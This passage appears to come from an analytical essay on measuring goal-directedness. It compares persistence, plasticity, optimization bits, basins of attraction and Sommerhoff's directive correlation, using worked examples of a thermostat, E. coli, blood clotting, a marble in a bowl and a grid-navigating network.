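Lee and McShea tested the measures on recordings of *E. coli* made at the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology. The cells swam in a narrow channel with a reservoir of attractant at one end and none at the other, so the concentration rose steadily along the channel. The cells can't digest this attractant, so the candidate goal was a higher concentration of a chemical signal rather than food. Lee and McShea dropped all tracks shorter than two seconds and noted each remaining cell's position every half second. They then divided the channel, which was 1,022 units long, into bands 100 units wide, with a shorter one at the end, and calculated persistence for each band.

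In the band from 500 to 600 units, 13,748 of 26,303 moves went up the gradient, 596.5 more than the 13,151.5 expected by chance. Cells that always moved up the gradient would have exceeded chance by 13,151.5 moves, so these cells achieved 596.5/13,151.5, or 0.045, of the possible improvement. Most other bands gave about 0.04. The bands at the two ends gave roughly 0 and 0.16, probably because cells there often swam out of view before their tracks were long enough to include.

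The score of 0.045, which seems very low for an organism that is good at climbing gradients, depends on how long a move lasts. If moves were independent and equally long, a cell that went the right way 52.3% of the time would be ahead after 101 moves, or about 50 seconds, in roughly 68% of cases. Counting each 50-second stretch as a single move would raise its persistence to about 0.35. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a run often lasts longer than half a second, so successive moves tend to go the same way. Anyone comparing two organisms on this measure therefore needs to choose the length of a move carefully.

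To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea drew a finishing line across the channel and used the cells that started up to 100 units down the gradient from it. With the line at 300 units, the slope was 1.40, giving a plasticity of 0.71. With the line at 100 units, further up the gradient, the slope was 1.99 and the plasticity was 0.50.

These figures look too high. If every half-second move covered the same distance, cells with a persistence of 0.045 would make a net gain of about 4.5 steps in every 100. Their paths would average some 22 times the direct distance, and their plasticity would be near 0.045. The likely explanation is selection bias, because Lee and McShea could use only cells that crossed the line while the camera was following them, and a cell that wanders is less likely to do that, particularly if it starts far away. They mention the problem but see no reason to expect a systematic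 error in the slope, which seems optimistic. This possible bias matters because they use the bacterium's low persistence and high plasticity as evidence that the two properties are partly independent. The walkers show that the properties can vary independently in principle, but the bacterial data are weak evidence that they do so in practice.

In the second demonstration, a person used one fingertip to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The plate had a 17-by-9 grid of points about 2.5 centimetres apart. The person started at the centre and moved from point to point along the grid lines until reaching the source, and repeated the search 40 times with the source in new places. Between 3 and 4 units from the source, the person made 120 moves, 85 of them good. Chance would have produced 53 good moves, given the grid and its edges. The person made 32 more than that, out of a possible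 67, so persistence was 32/67, or 0.48.

On average, the person began to feel the heat about 3.9 units away. Within 4 units, persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48, and from 4 to 12 units it was between 0.09 and 0.26. It stayed above zero there because the person could see the edges of the plate and tended to move towards unexplored ground. Beyond 12 units, persistence ranged from −0.24 to 1, but each score is based on 11 moves or fewer.

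The person's plasticity was only 0.18, from a slope of 5.67, partly because the person had no heat to follow for much of a long search. The grid also lowered the score, because Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line but path length in grid moves. A source three units across and four up is five units away but takes seven moves to reach, even for someone who knows exactly where it is. Lee and McShea warn against using these figures to compare people with bacteria, since the set-ups were so different.

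The measures also work only under fairly strict conditions. The experimenter has to know where the goal is, and the goal has to be outside the system, stay put and attract the system. A rabbit running away from a fox doesn't fit, because it is avoiding something rather than approaching it. The calculation needs many paths, either from one system or from a group of similar ones, and for plasticity these have to start at different distances from the goal. Lee and McShea deliberately set no threshold score at which a system becomes goal-directed, and they used the measures only on systems that people already agree are goal-directed. A marble released at the rim of a bowl would score 1 on both measures, because every move takes it nearer the bottom until it first arrives.

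### Target sets and basins of attraction

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system in terms of its possible states instead of its moves. The system must tend to evolve towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction. It must also keep evolving towards those target states despite disturbances along the way.

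Flint's clearest example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly adjusts x to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. At each step the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope, 4x(x² − 2). The slope at 1 is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and later guesses rise gradually to 1.41421. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it continues from 3 and reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone overwrote an important variable partway through.

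Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, but it is smaller than that. From −1 the program goes to −1.41421, where the function is also zero. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops immediately and prints 0. From 100 the first step overshoots to about −3,900, and the next steps are far larger. But an experimenter who tried only numbers between 1 and 10 would see the program recover every time.

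Some systems do not meet the definition at all. Billiard balls always come to rest, but if someone moves one while they are rolling, they will probably come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite nudged out of its orbit stays in the new orbit.

Among systems that pass, Flint grades robustness by how many kinds of disturbance they can recover from and how large those disturbances can be. A ball rolling into a valley recovers from a push. Adding a robot that moves the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the ball can then also get past a barrier. But the robot also adds new weaknesses, since changing a single bit of its memory might stop it working. A change of similar size might instead reverse a sign in its calculations, so that it carries the ball to the highest point. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny change can give it a new target without making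 it less robust. A thermostat with a dial seems to be retargetable, while the ball alone is not.

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but doesn't say how small.

### Measuring optimization in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, had already proposed a way to put a figure on the size of the target. We list the possible outcomes, rank them from best to worst, and find the proportion that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The score is the base-2 logarithm of one over that proportion:

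bits = log₂(1/p)

An outcome in the top 1/1,024 of possible outcomes scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight, or 1 in 4, are at least as good, and 4 is 2².

The calculation needs a baseline, because outcomes are rarely all equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) redefines p as the probability of doing at least as well by default, for example if the system had done nothing. A commenter on that post points out that getting a taco should score more bits in a desert than in Berkeley, where it is easy, but it will only do so if the baseline already reflects that difference. We can sometimes measure a baseline, for instance by watching the same cells in a uniform liquid, so the commenter overstates a little in concluding that finding the right baseline is essentially the whole problem. But where nobody can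 run the comparison, the number of bits mostly reflects an assumption about the baseline.

The measure also needs a ranking of outcomes, and people can choose one afterwards to fit what happened. If a coin is flipped 30 times, there are about a billion possible sequences, and anyone who declares the actual one to be the best can credit the coin with 30 bits of optimization. *Defining optimization* notes that one could do the same for any process by naming its exact outcome as the target. Yudkowsky answers that ascribing a goal is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description of what happens. Specifying the coin's sequence as the goal takes 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter.

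Even with a fair ranking, a positive score is weak evidence. A process that picks one of eight outcomes at random scores about 1.1 bits on average, and 3 bits when it happens to pick the best. Persistence already subtracts what chance would produce. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* raises a related objection. If we know that any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

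Ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to correct this with a utility function. But the version it tests depends on how bad the worst outcome on the list is, even if that outcome never happens, and the post leaves the problem open.

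Measuring bits and testing for recovery can lead to opposite conclusions. Flint discusses Daniel Filan's example of a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle. If the bottle holds just ten molecules, and the baseline is that each molecule is as likely to be outside as inside, the chance of finding all ten inside is 1 in 1,024, so the cap scores 10 bits. But Flint's definition excludes the cap, because a molecule that someone moves outside has no tendency to go back in.

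### Scoring the thermostat, the bacterium and the network

The table shows the four measures for three of the test cases. The thermostat figures are for the on-off thermostat in the example house on a 5 °C day, and the network figures are for a network that always takes the shortest route on a 7-by-7 grid.

| | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Grid network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1 while the room is returning to 20 °C | About 0.04 per half second | 1 on an open grid, 0.53 on the detour below |
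| Plasticity | 1 | 0.50 and 0.71 reported, probably too high | 1 on an open grid, counting distance in moves |
| Optimizing system? | Yes, if it is above −10 °C outside and there is oil | Loosely, as an average over many cells | Yes, together with its grid |
| Bits | 4.9 for staying within half a degree of 20 °C | 3.3 for reaching the richest tenth of the channel | 5.6 for reaching the marked square |

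The thermostat shows persistence only while the room is returning to the target temperature. If someone airs the room until it is 15 °C and then shuts the window, the boiler starts and every reading is closer to 20 °C than the last. Once the room has warmed up, it drifts between 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C. If the goal is exactly 20 °C, about half of these readings move away from it, so persistence is about 0 even though the thermostat is working perfectly. Lee and McShea end a trial when the system reaches its goal, so their measures are better suited to systems that reach a goal than to systems that maintain one. Defining the goal as the whole range from 19.5 °C to 20.5 °C avoids this problem. The condition about oil is similar to one that Flint accepts for every optimizing system, since they all run down eventually and we must either assume a power supply or set a time limit.

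The bacterium fits Flint's definition only loosely because a single cell never settles. It wanders in and out of the richest region, so the target has to be a region, and the cell's tendency to be there can only be statistical. For the same reason, one cell's 3.3 bits mean little. If the baseline spreads cells evenly along the channel, one in ten would be in the richest tenth by chance.

The network's 5.6 bits come from treating all 49 squares as equally likely places to end up. If the marked square is next to the starting square, away from the edges, and the network gets just one move, a random move would succeed one time in four. Against that baseline, the same success is worth 2 bits.

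Walls cause a different problem. If the experimenter measures distance in a straight line, a network can lose points for taking a necessary detour. Suppose the marked square is two squares to the right of the start, and a wall three squares high, centred on the start's row, blocks the way. The shortest route is two moves up, two right and two down. Both upward moves take the network further from the goal in a straight line, so only four of its six moves are good. A random legal move would be good about 29% of the time, averaged over the six squares the network moves from, so persistence is (0.667 − 0.292)/0.708, or 0.53. If the experimenter instead measures distance along the shortest open route, all six moves are good and the score is 1.

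### Which disturbances to try

An experimenter who counts moves accurately can still get the wrong answer by choosing the wrong disturbances, and this is probably the main source of error in all these tests. For example, if the boiler has no thermostat and someone airs the room on a 5 °C day, the temperature still climbs back to 20 °C after the window is shut. It climbs more slowly than it would with a thermostat, but each reading is closer to 20 °C than the last, so the boiler scores 1 for persistence, 1 for plasticity and 4.9 bits, the same as the thermostat.

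When the temperature outside falls to −5 °C, the thermostat keeps the room in its range, but the house with the fixed boiler cools steadily to 10 °C. Each of that house's readings is further from the goal than the last, and its persistence is −1. Its bits drop from 4.9 to 1, because half the temperatures the boiler could maintain in that weather are at least as close to 20 °C as 10 °C is. The experimenter who aired the room measured correctly, but could not have distinguished the two systems with that disturbance.

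Bedau and Kodaj disagree about the marble for the same reason. Bedau counts it as persistent because it returns to the bottom after something deflects it. Kodaj says it is obviously not persistent, because barriers on the side of the bowl would stop it, whereas a rat would go round them. Each is right about the kind of disturbance he considers, but they consider different kinds.

Trying more disturbances doesn't help much unless they are of different kinds. Kodaj discusses the philosopher Andrew Woodfield's objection that we can make any behaviour look plastic by describing the starting states more finely. A rat that finds its food from only one starting state will also find it from any number of states that differ from that one by a single molecule. Kodaj replies that we should describe the start, the route and the end at the same level of detail. This deals with the molecules, but a similar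 problem arises with ordinary disturbances. One experimenter tests the thermostat at a hundred outdoor temperatures between 0 °C and 10 °C, then cuts a wire, and reports recovery from 100 disturbances out of 101. Another tries one mild day, one day at −15 °C, a lamp under the switch and a cut wire, and reports recovery from one out of four. Flint's definition of robustness has the same weakness, since it includes no rule for weighing a range of temperatures against a cut wire.

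It is probably better to report the results separately for each kind of disturbance than to combine them. Lee and McShea report persistence separately for each distance, which shows where the person began to feel the heat. An overall average would have hidden that. The experimenter should include at least one disturbance that the comparison case is expected to fail, as the fixed boiler fails in cold weather.

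A small network that passes a test on every combination of starting square and marked square on an open grid may have merely stored its moves, and a single new wall might be enough to stop it. Testing every combination therefore doesn't remove the need to choose which disturbances to test.

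## Checking whether responses match circumstances

A system can also show that it is directed at an outcome by responding as its circumstances require. The experimenter checks whether the response fits the circumstances, and whether the system would also have responded fittingly if they had been different. The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff developed this idea in *Analytical Biology* (1950) and called the relation between response and circumstances "directive correlation". He wanted to know how "blind, stupid, and by inclination chaotic" atoms could obey the laws of physics and still make up organisms that behave as if they had purposes. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and early cybernetician, copied this description of atoms into his journal in January 1952 (ashby.info, 1952).

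### Sommerhoff's definition

The definition relates four things at three different times. The coenetic variable comes first (the name is from a Greek word for "common"). Later come the circumstance and the response, which occur together. Last comes the outcome, which Sommerhoff called the focal condition. The response is directively correlated with the circumstance, with respect to that outcome, if there is a set of alternative values of the coenetic variable for which three things are true:

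1. Changing the coenetic variable from one of these values to another changes both the circumstance and the response.
2. Every pair of circumstance and response that results brings about the outcome.
3. Mismatched pairs, with the circumstance from one case and the response from another, do not bring it about.

The first clause excludes a system that always does the same thing. It also explains how a response can suit a circumstance without either causing the other, since both depend on something earlier. The third clause makes sure that the response matters. (Sommerhoff also required that the circumstance and the response be able to vary independently, a condition that matters mainly for marbles and pendulums.)

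*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a hunter firing at a pheasant. The bird's angle of approach varies, and it determines both where the bird will be when the shot arrives and, through the hunter's eyes, where the gun points. A shot aimed at a bird coming from the left would miss one coming from the right.

### Three kinds of weather and three heat settings

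The example house, which loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than outdoors, can illustrate all three clauses. Each evening a cold, mild or warm air mass approaches, and by morning it brings the outdoor temperature to 0 °C, 8 °C or 16 °C. Overnight, a controller reads the forecast and fixes the boiler's output for the next day. The table shows the temperature the room settles at.

| Weather | High heating (4,000 W) | Medium heating (2,400 W) | Low heating (800 W) |
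|---|---|---|---|
| Cold (0 °C) | 20 °C | 12 °C | 4 °C |
| Mild (8 °C) | 28 °C | 20 °C | 12 °C |
| Warm (16 °C) | 36 °C | 28 °C | 20 °C |

Here the approaching air is the coenetic variable, the day's weather is the circumstance and the heat setting is the response. Each of the three kinds of weather needs a different heat setting to make the room comfortable, so a controller that always matches the setting to the weather always succeeds. If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, a boiler that is stuck on one setting or picks one at random succeeds one day in three.

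We can also measure how much information the response carries about the circumstance. Someone who sees only the boiler's setting can tell which of three equally likely kinds of weather it is, so the setting carries log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. The stuck boiler's setting carries none. If the controller chooses the right setting nine times in ten in each kind of weather and splits its mistakes evenly between the other two settings, the room is comfortable on 90% of days and the setting carries about 1.02 bits.

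But the heating setting can carry full information about the weather without keeping the room comfortable. There are 27 possible rules that assign one setting to each kind of weather (3 × 3 × 3). The six that use every setting once all carry the full 1.58 bits. One of the six always gives a comfortable room, three succeed in only one kind of weather, and two never succeed. A controller that chose medium heating for cold days, low for mild days and high for warm days would leave the room at 12 °C, 12 °C and 36 °C. An experimenter who measured only how strongly the heating depends on the weather would give it the same score as the controller that always succeeds.

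*Final models* (Compagno, 2023) shows how a goal could appear in statistics, using a simpler house where the weather is good or bad and the heating is on or off. The weather has no physical effect on the switch. But if the occupant wants the room warm and not hot, the heating is on exactly when the weather is bad, so the two variables become dependent. If the occupant cares only about the electricity bill, they stay independent. Compagno holds that the goal of never having a hot room would also make them dependent, but an occupant could achieve it by never turning the heating on, which would leave the variables independent. Sommerhoff's definition excludes this case because the response doesn't vary.

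### Ashby's version and the number of responses

Ashby kept returning to the definition. According to ashby.info's *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, an index to his journal, he tried a version in set theory in 1958 and an algebraic one in 1961. In the version that Conant and Ashby published, D is the set of disturbances, which they identify with Sommerhoff's coenetic variable, and G is the set of good outcomes. Each disturbance d leads to a circumstance φ(d) and a response ρ(d), and the function ψ gives the outcome of the two together. Regulation succeeds if, for every d in D:

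ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) ∈ G

On a cold day in the example, φ(d) is 0 °C outdoors, ρ(d) is 4,000 watts, and ψ gives a room temperature of 20 °C, which is in G. This condition restates Sommerhoff's second clause but leaves out the third. If every possible pair of circumstance and response gave a good outcome, any rule would satisfy the condition, including that of a stuck boiler. This may not matter to an engineer who only wants a comfortable house, but Sommerhoff's version is a better test of goal-directedness.

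Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a short account of Ashby's 1956 textbook, explains Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the situation has possible states. If the boiler had only the high and medium settings, the room could be comfortable in at most two of the three kinds of weather. More generally, if no setting gives the same result in two kinds of weather, the number of different results is at least the number of kinds of weather divided by the number of settings. Three kinds of weather divided by two settings is 1.5, so there must be at least two different room temperatures.

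Psych Safety's wording is slightly too strong, because only states that need different responses count. If the occupants were comfortable at any temperature from 12 °C to 28 °C, medium heating would suit all three kinds of weather. The forecast controller would no longer show directive correlation across all three, because some mismatched pairs of weather and heating would also succeed. It would still show directive correlation across cold and warm days alone, since low heating on a cold day gives 4 °C and high heating on a warm day gives 36 °C, both outside the comfortable range.

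A system can have enough responses and still use the wrong ones. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best possible regulators assigns one response to each state of the system it regulates, and they conclude that it must be a model of that system. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* describes this as a stronger form of requisite variety. But very little is required to count as a model here. A list that pairs cold with high heat, mild with medium, and warm with low would qualify.

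The theorem also measures success by how little the outcome varies, regardless of whether the room is comfortable. If the boiler had a fourth setting of 5,600 watts, a controller could keep the room at 28 °C in all three kinds of weather and would score as well as one that kept it at 20 °C, so the experimenter still has to specify the outcome.

### Responding before anything goes wrong

Feedback is one way to produce directive correlation. The smooth thermostat in the earlier example supplies 9 units of heat when it is 10 °C outdoors, which keeps the room at 19 °C, and 18 units when it is 0 °C, which keeps the room at 18 °C. If we swap the two responses, the room settles at 28 °C when it is 10 °C outdoors and at 9 °C when it is 0 °C. The thermostat therefore passes if the candidate goal is a room between 18 °C and 20 °C.

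However, the definition doesn't require an error to occur first. Conant and Ashby describe a cow whose brain contains a centre that increases heat production when the blood cools. If someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. They regard control by error as primitive because it can never remove the error completely. That seems a little harsh, since the thermostat coped with an open window better than the outdoor sensor did.

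Some responses begin weeks before the circumstances they suit. Snowshoe hares are brown in summer and turn white for winter, a change triggered mainly by shortening days. The time of year is the coenetic variable, because it affects both whether there is snow on the ground and, through day length, the colour of the hare's coat. White fur on snow and brown fur on bare ground are hard for a predator to see, while the other two combinations are conspicuous. Because the hare starts to change before the snow arrives, an experimenter looking for negative feedback between coat and background would find none, but one looking for directive correlation would compare the seasons and find a good match.

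The match depends on day length remaining a good guide to snow. If the snow comes three weeks late, the hares turn white anyway and stand out against brown ground.

### Clotting without a wound

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, find the same arrangement in blood clotting. Platelets, the small cell fragments that help to start a clot, have to respond quickly when an artery is cut. They have no receptor for injuries. Collagen, a large protein that an injury exposes to the blood, activates them through GPO, a sequence of three amino acids that occurs repeatedly in it. Hill and colleagues point out that injuries come in many forms and can expose different amounts of collagen, whereas the GPO sequence is simple and constant.

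They call the sequence a marker. A marker is distinct from the thing the behaviour is directed at, but is a feature of that thing or reliably associated with it, and the organism could use the marker to achieve the goal. In Sommerhoff's terms, the cut is the coenetic variable, the open wound is the circumstance and the clot is the response. The marker lies on the path from the cut to the clot.

The GPO sequence can also be present on a fatty deposit in an artery where there is no injury. The platelets respond as they would to a wound, and the clot may block the artery. The response matches the marker but not the circumstance. If 990 of every 1,000 exposures came from wounds and 10 from fatty deposits, and a clot formed every time, clotting would match the marker 1,000 times and a wound 990 times. A study of wounds alone would show no difference between matching the marker and matching a wound.

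The example also shows that the experimenter must name the outcome carefully. Hill and colleagues say the goal of clotting is to prevent life-threatening blood loss. A clot in an uninjured artery doesn't cause any blood loss, so with that outcome a mismatched pair succeeds and Sommerhoff's third clause fails. They deal with such cases by making standards of correctness part of goal-directedness, so that a clot must be timely, well placed and the right size. But it seems simpler to name a fuller outcome, such as blood that stays in the vessels and keeps flowing. Both kinds of mismatch then fail, and the definition doesn't need separate standards of correctness.

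Markers are common even where there is feedback. Food takes hours to nourish the tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Animals instead stop eating partly because their stomachs stretch. They can also learn new markers, such as a neutral object that repeatedly appears just before food. Hill and colleagues stress that a marker can take any physical form, provided it leads to the right action at the right time. In a trained network, almost any feature that accompanied the right circumstance in training could therefore end up controlling the response.

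### Estimating the match in a network

We can measure how much a match contributes by randomly reassigning the responses to circumstances. In the earlier example, *E. coli* made a net gain of 25 seconds of swimming up the gradient over 100 runs. If we assign the same run lengths to directions at random, the expected time is 62.5 seconds each way and the expected net gain is zero. All of the cell's progress therefore comes from the match between direction and run length. The strict definition would not count this match, because even a short downward run takes the cell away from the food.

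A similar experiment would work for the grid network. Suppose a wall runs across the grid with one gap, at the left, centre or right, and the marked square is on the far side. The coenetic variable is the layout that the experimenter's program selects before each run. It determines both the position of the gap and the picture that the network receives. The candidate goal is to reach the marked square by a route at most one and a half times as long as the shortest one.

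The experimenter runs the network 30 times on each of the three layouts and records the gap's position, the network's moves and whether it arrived. Suppose it succeeds in 81 of the 90 runs, or 90%. The experimenter then replays each recorded list of moves on the other two layouts, which makes 180 mismatched pairs. If only 9 of these succeed, or 5%, matching the moves to the layout has raised the success rate by 85 percentage points. A network that always headed for the left-hand gap would succeed a third of the time in both parts of the experiment, so the difference would be zero. The difference would also be zero if the network took a route that worked equally well on every layout, however often it arrived.

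The experimenter can use the same records to estimate how much information the network's moves carry about the gap, by comparing the gap it headed for in each run with the actual gap. Small samples make this estimate too high, because some dependence appears by chance. With three gaps, a network that ignored the layout would appear to carry about 0.03 bits on average over 90 runs, and roughly a third of a bit over nine. Repeatedly shuffling which moves are paired with which gaps and recalculating gives an estimate of how much to subtract.

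Replaying the moves shows that the match matters, but not which feature of the picture produces it. Compagno illustrates the general problem with ice cream sales and shark attacks, which rise together because hot weather increases both. Giving away ice cream all year would not increase the attacks. If every training picture had a dark square beside the gap, the experimenter could not tell from watching the network on such pictures whether it was using the square or the gap. To find out, the experimenter has to move the square and leave the gap where it is. If the network then heads for the square and runs into the wall, it was using the square to find the gap.

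The outcome is also ambiguous because every successful route passes through the gap. The network's moves match the goal of reaching the gap at least as well as they match the goal of reaching the marked square beyond it. MacDermott and colleagues prove a similar result for their measure, under which a decision that affects an outcome only through an intermediate variable scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. A good match with the gap therefore doesn't show that the network would stop there.

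### Coincidences, stored answers and the choice of alternatives

Coincidence is a harder problem for the definition than it first appears. Compagno imagines a man who goes to the cinema and happens to meet someone he hasn't seen for years. He suggests we would need data about many screenings to tell whether the man went there to meet that person. If the two chose their evenings independently, the definition gives the right answer, because no earlier condition makes the evenings vary together.

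But suppose both men admire the same director, and the cinema is showing one of her films on Tuesday only. If the screening had been on Thursday, both would have gone on Thursday. The date of the screening therefore determines which evening both men go out, and they meet if and only if they go out on the same evening. This case satisfies every clause of the definition, and data from many screenings would confirm that, yet neither man went in order to meet the other.

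An experimenter could expose this by changing the circumstance in some other way. If the cinema gives the second man a ticket for a private showing on Wednesday and tells the first man about it, the first man will still go on Tuesday unless he wants the meeting. It therefore seems sensible to vary the circumstance through several causes, and to treat a match that depends on only one of them as weak evidence. The snowshoe hare does rather badly by this standard, since its coat changes with the length of the day and responds little to an early snowfall. The system-property theory leaves history out, so it doesn't allow us to distinguish the hare from the cinema-goer on the grounds that natural selection favoured the change of coat because it gave concealment.

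A controller that looks up memorized responses in a list with three entries also matches the weather perfectly, because directive correlation doesn't depend on how the system arrives at its response. A fourth kind of weather can sometimes distinguish lookup from calculation. At −8 °C the house needs 5,600 watts. A controller that multiplies the difference between 20 °C and the outdoor temperature by 200 will supply that amount, while one that uses the "cold" entry will supply 4,000 watts and leave the room at 12 °C. Failing this test is good evidence of a short list, but passing it is only weak evidence of calculation, since the controller may have a longer list.

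Finally, the definition refers to a set of alternative values without saying which values belong in it. The first clause fails if the set contains only mild weather, because nothing varies, and the second fails if the set includes a day too cold for the boiler. The experimenter therefore has to state the set, just as they have to state the range of disturbances in other tests.

Unlike a count of recoveries, the information score doesn't rise when the weather is described more finely, for instance by separating cold Mondays from cold Tuesdays, because the heating doesn't distinguish them. But the score depends on how often each kind of weather occurs. If 80% of days are mild and the rest are equally divided between cold and warm, perfect matching scores only about 0.92 bits, and a boiler stuck on medium is right four days in five. In the laboratory, the experimenter can avoid this problem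 by presenting each alternative equally often.

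## Telling goal-seeking from settling into equilibrium

A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push, so it scores far higher than *E. coli* on Lee and McShea's measures. Bedau calls the task of finding a condition that excludes such systems the "equilibrium problem". The condition can't exclude every system that returns to a steady state, because some goal-directed systems do too, such as the kidneys and muscles that keep blood at about 90% water.

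One response is to accept that the marble has a goal, but Bedau mentions two problems with this. Nagel admitted that nearly every process would then count as goal-directed, so the term would no longer distinguish anything. Broken systems would also acquire new goals. If the boiler in the example house fails on a 5 °C day, the house cools to 5 °C and returns to that temperature after any disturbance, so we would have to say that 5 °C is now its goal.

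Another response, that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state, faces two objections. An undiscovered species presumably has goals that interest nobody, and the marble doesn't gain a goal because a child cares where it stops.

The remaining option is to add a requirement that excludes the marble but keeps the thermostat and the bacterium. The house with the fixed boiler and no thermostat is a harder case. On a 5 °C day it returns to 20 °C after a disturbance, much like the marble, but its boiler has to keep burning oil to maintain that temperature.

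### Nagel's independence requirement

Nagel required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent. Within certain limits, any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment.

Suppose the marble weighs 5 grams and the bowl is part of a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres. Gravity pushes the marble back with a force of about 0.005 newtons when it is 1 centimetre from the bottom, and about 0.01 newtons when it is 2 centimetres away. The marble's position determines the force. In the house with the thermostat, someone could disconnect the boiler and leave a cold room without heat, or run the boiler at full power in a room that is already at 25 °C. The laws of physics allow any combination of room temperature and boiler output, and only the wiring ensures that a cold room gets heat.

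Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a device whose two spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the engine's steam supply. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. *E. coli* also meets the requirement. Some mutants tumble almost constantly and others hardly ever, so no law of nature ties the rate of tumbling to the food supply.

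The requirement depends on what we currently know about physics. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports that Nagel meant independence relative to the known laws of nature, and accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science. Nagel had already noted that people before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed. Dependence on current knowledge is a little awkward for a theory that says goal-directedness is a property the system has now, but it makes no practical difference for thermostats because the relevant physics is well established.

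It is a bigger problem that Nagel didn't make clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries several readings and finds a counterexample to each, usually a pendulum, which settles just as a marble does:

- *Any two variables.* A pendulum can hang from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Temperature and gravity are independent, but the pendulum still has no goal.
- *Two restoring forces.* The kidneys and muscles pass, but so does a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. The thermostat would probably fail, because only the boiler can warm a cold room.
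- *Two coordinated restoring forces.* This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds directly only to the water in the blood.
- *Disturbing forces that are independent of restoring forces.* This excludes pendulums, but it also excludes most systems with goals. A system that compensates for disturbances has to match its restoring force to the disturbing one.

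Nagel dealt with the last difficulty by making an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about through its structure. A governor, for example, balances the forces only while it is connected to the engine. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl also owes its balance to structure, since the marble no longer returns to the bottom if the bowl is shattered. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, raises the related objection that a governor and the process that manufactured it both obey natural laws, so there seems to be no principled way to separate lawlike processes from others.

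Both objections seem right, but the two kinds of system still differ in a way an experimenter can test. The thermostat and *E. coli* each respond to a signal that an experimenter can falsify without changing the real situation. A lamp under the thermostat's strip makes the boiler give less heat, although the room is no warmer, and *E. coli* climbs a gradient of a chemical it can't digest. The marble doesn't respond to a signal of this kind, so to change the force on it, the experimenter has to move it, add another force or reshape the bowl. A false signal has no effect on the fixed boiler either, because that boiler doesn't respond to anything.

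This version also handles Bedau's most elaborate counterexample, which targets the suggestion that the connection between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. He imagines a steel bob hanging on a rubber band above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The temperature of the band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The arrangement is indirect, but nothing in it carries a signal about the bob's position.

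The grid network also meets the requirement, because an experimenter can show it a picture with the marked square in the wrong place. But so does an untrained network, which also receives pictures and produces moves. The requirement therefore excludes the marble, but meeting it isn't enough to show that a system has a goal. The system still has to pass a test such as recovery from disturbance.

### An internal program

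In 1958, the biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" for the goal-directedness of organisms. He wanted to avoid suggesting an inner urge like the one that, for Aristotle, made stones seek the centre of the earth. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later narrowed the word to processes guided by an internal program, such as a bird's migration. He called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches its end state simply by following physical laws, as a rolling marble does.

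The distinction works for the bacterium, which has DNA, and for the marble, which has nothing similar. The thermostat is harder to classify. According to *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024), Mayr meant to include the artefacts that organisms make, particularly computers. A digital thermostat passes because it runs code, but the one in the example has only a metal strip and a dial. If the dial's position counts as a program because it determines where the temperature settles, the shape of a bowl should count too, because it determines where the marble settles. If the dial's position doesn't count, a digital thermostat and a mechanical one will be classified differently even when they behave identically.

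Suppes describes three objections that Nagel made to defining goal-directedness by a program. First, people don't normally mention programs when they explain what makes a process goal-directed, so a program doesn't seem essential. Second, a program isn't sufficient, because the knee-jerk reflex has one and lacks persistence. Third, Nagel thought Mayr's distinction between open programs, which experience can modify, and closed ones was hard to apply in practice. McShea's example of a car supports the second objection. The car's program lists every turn of the wheel and every press of the pedals, but the car has no guidance from outside, so the slightest error would ruin the journey.

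The genome may not be much of a program. McShea and Babcock point out that the genes inside a cell contain no information about where in the embryo that cell is. In a fruit fly, chemical gradients across the whole embryo guide its division into segments. In *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, Cuciniello (2026) objects that if a process looks goal-directed because genes program it, and natural selection produced the program, then natural selection explains the process without any reference to the organism's goal. Mayr's proposal therefore fits badly with the system-property theory, which leaves history out.

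A trained network has a program, whether we mean the code that multiplies and adds the numbers or the weights. An untrained network runs the same code and also has weights, so finding a program doesn't show that training has given the network a goal.

### A supply of energy

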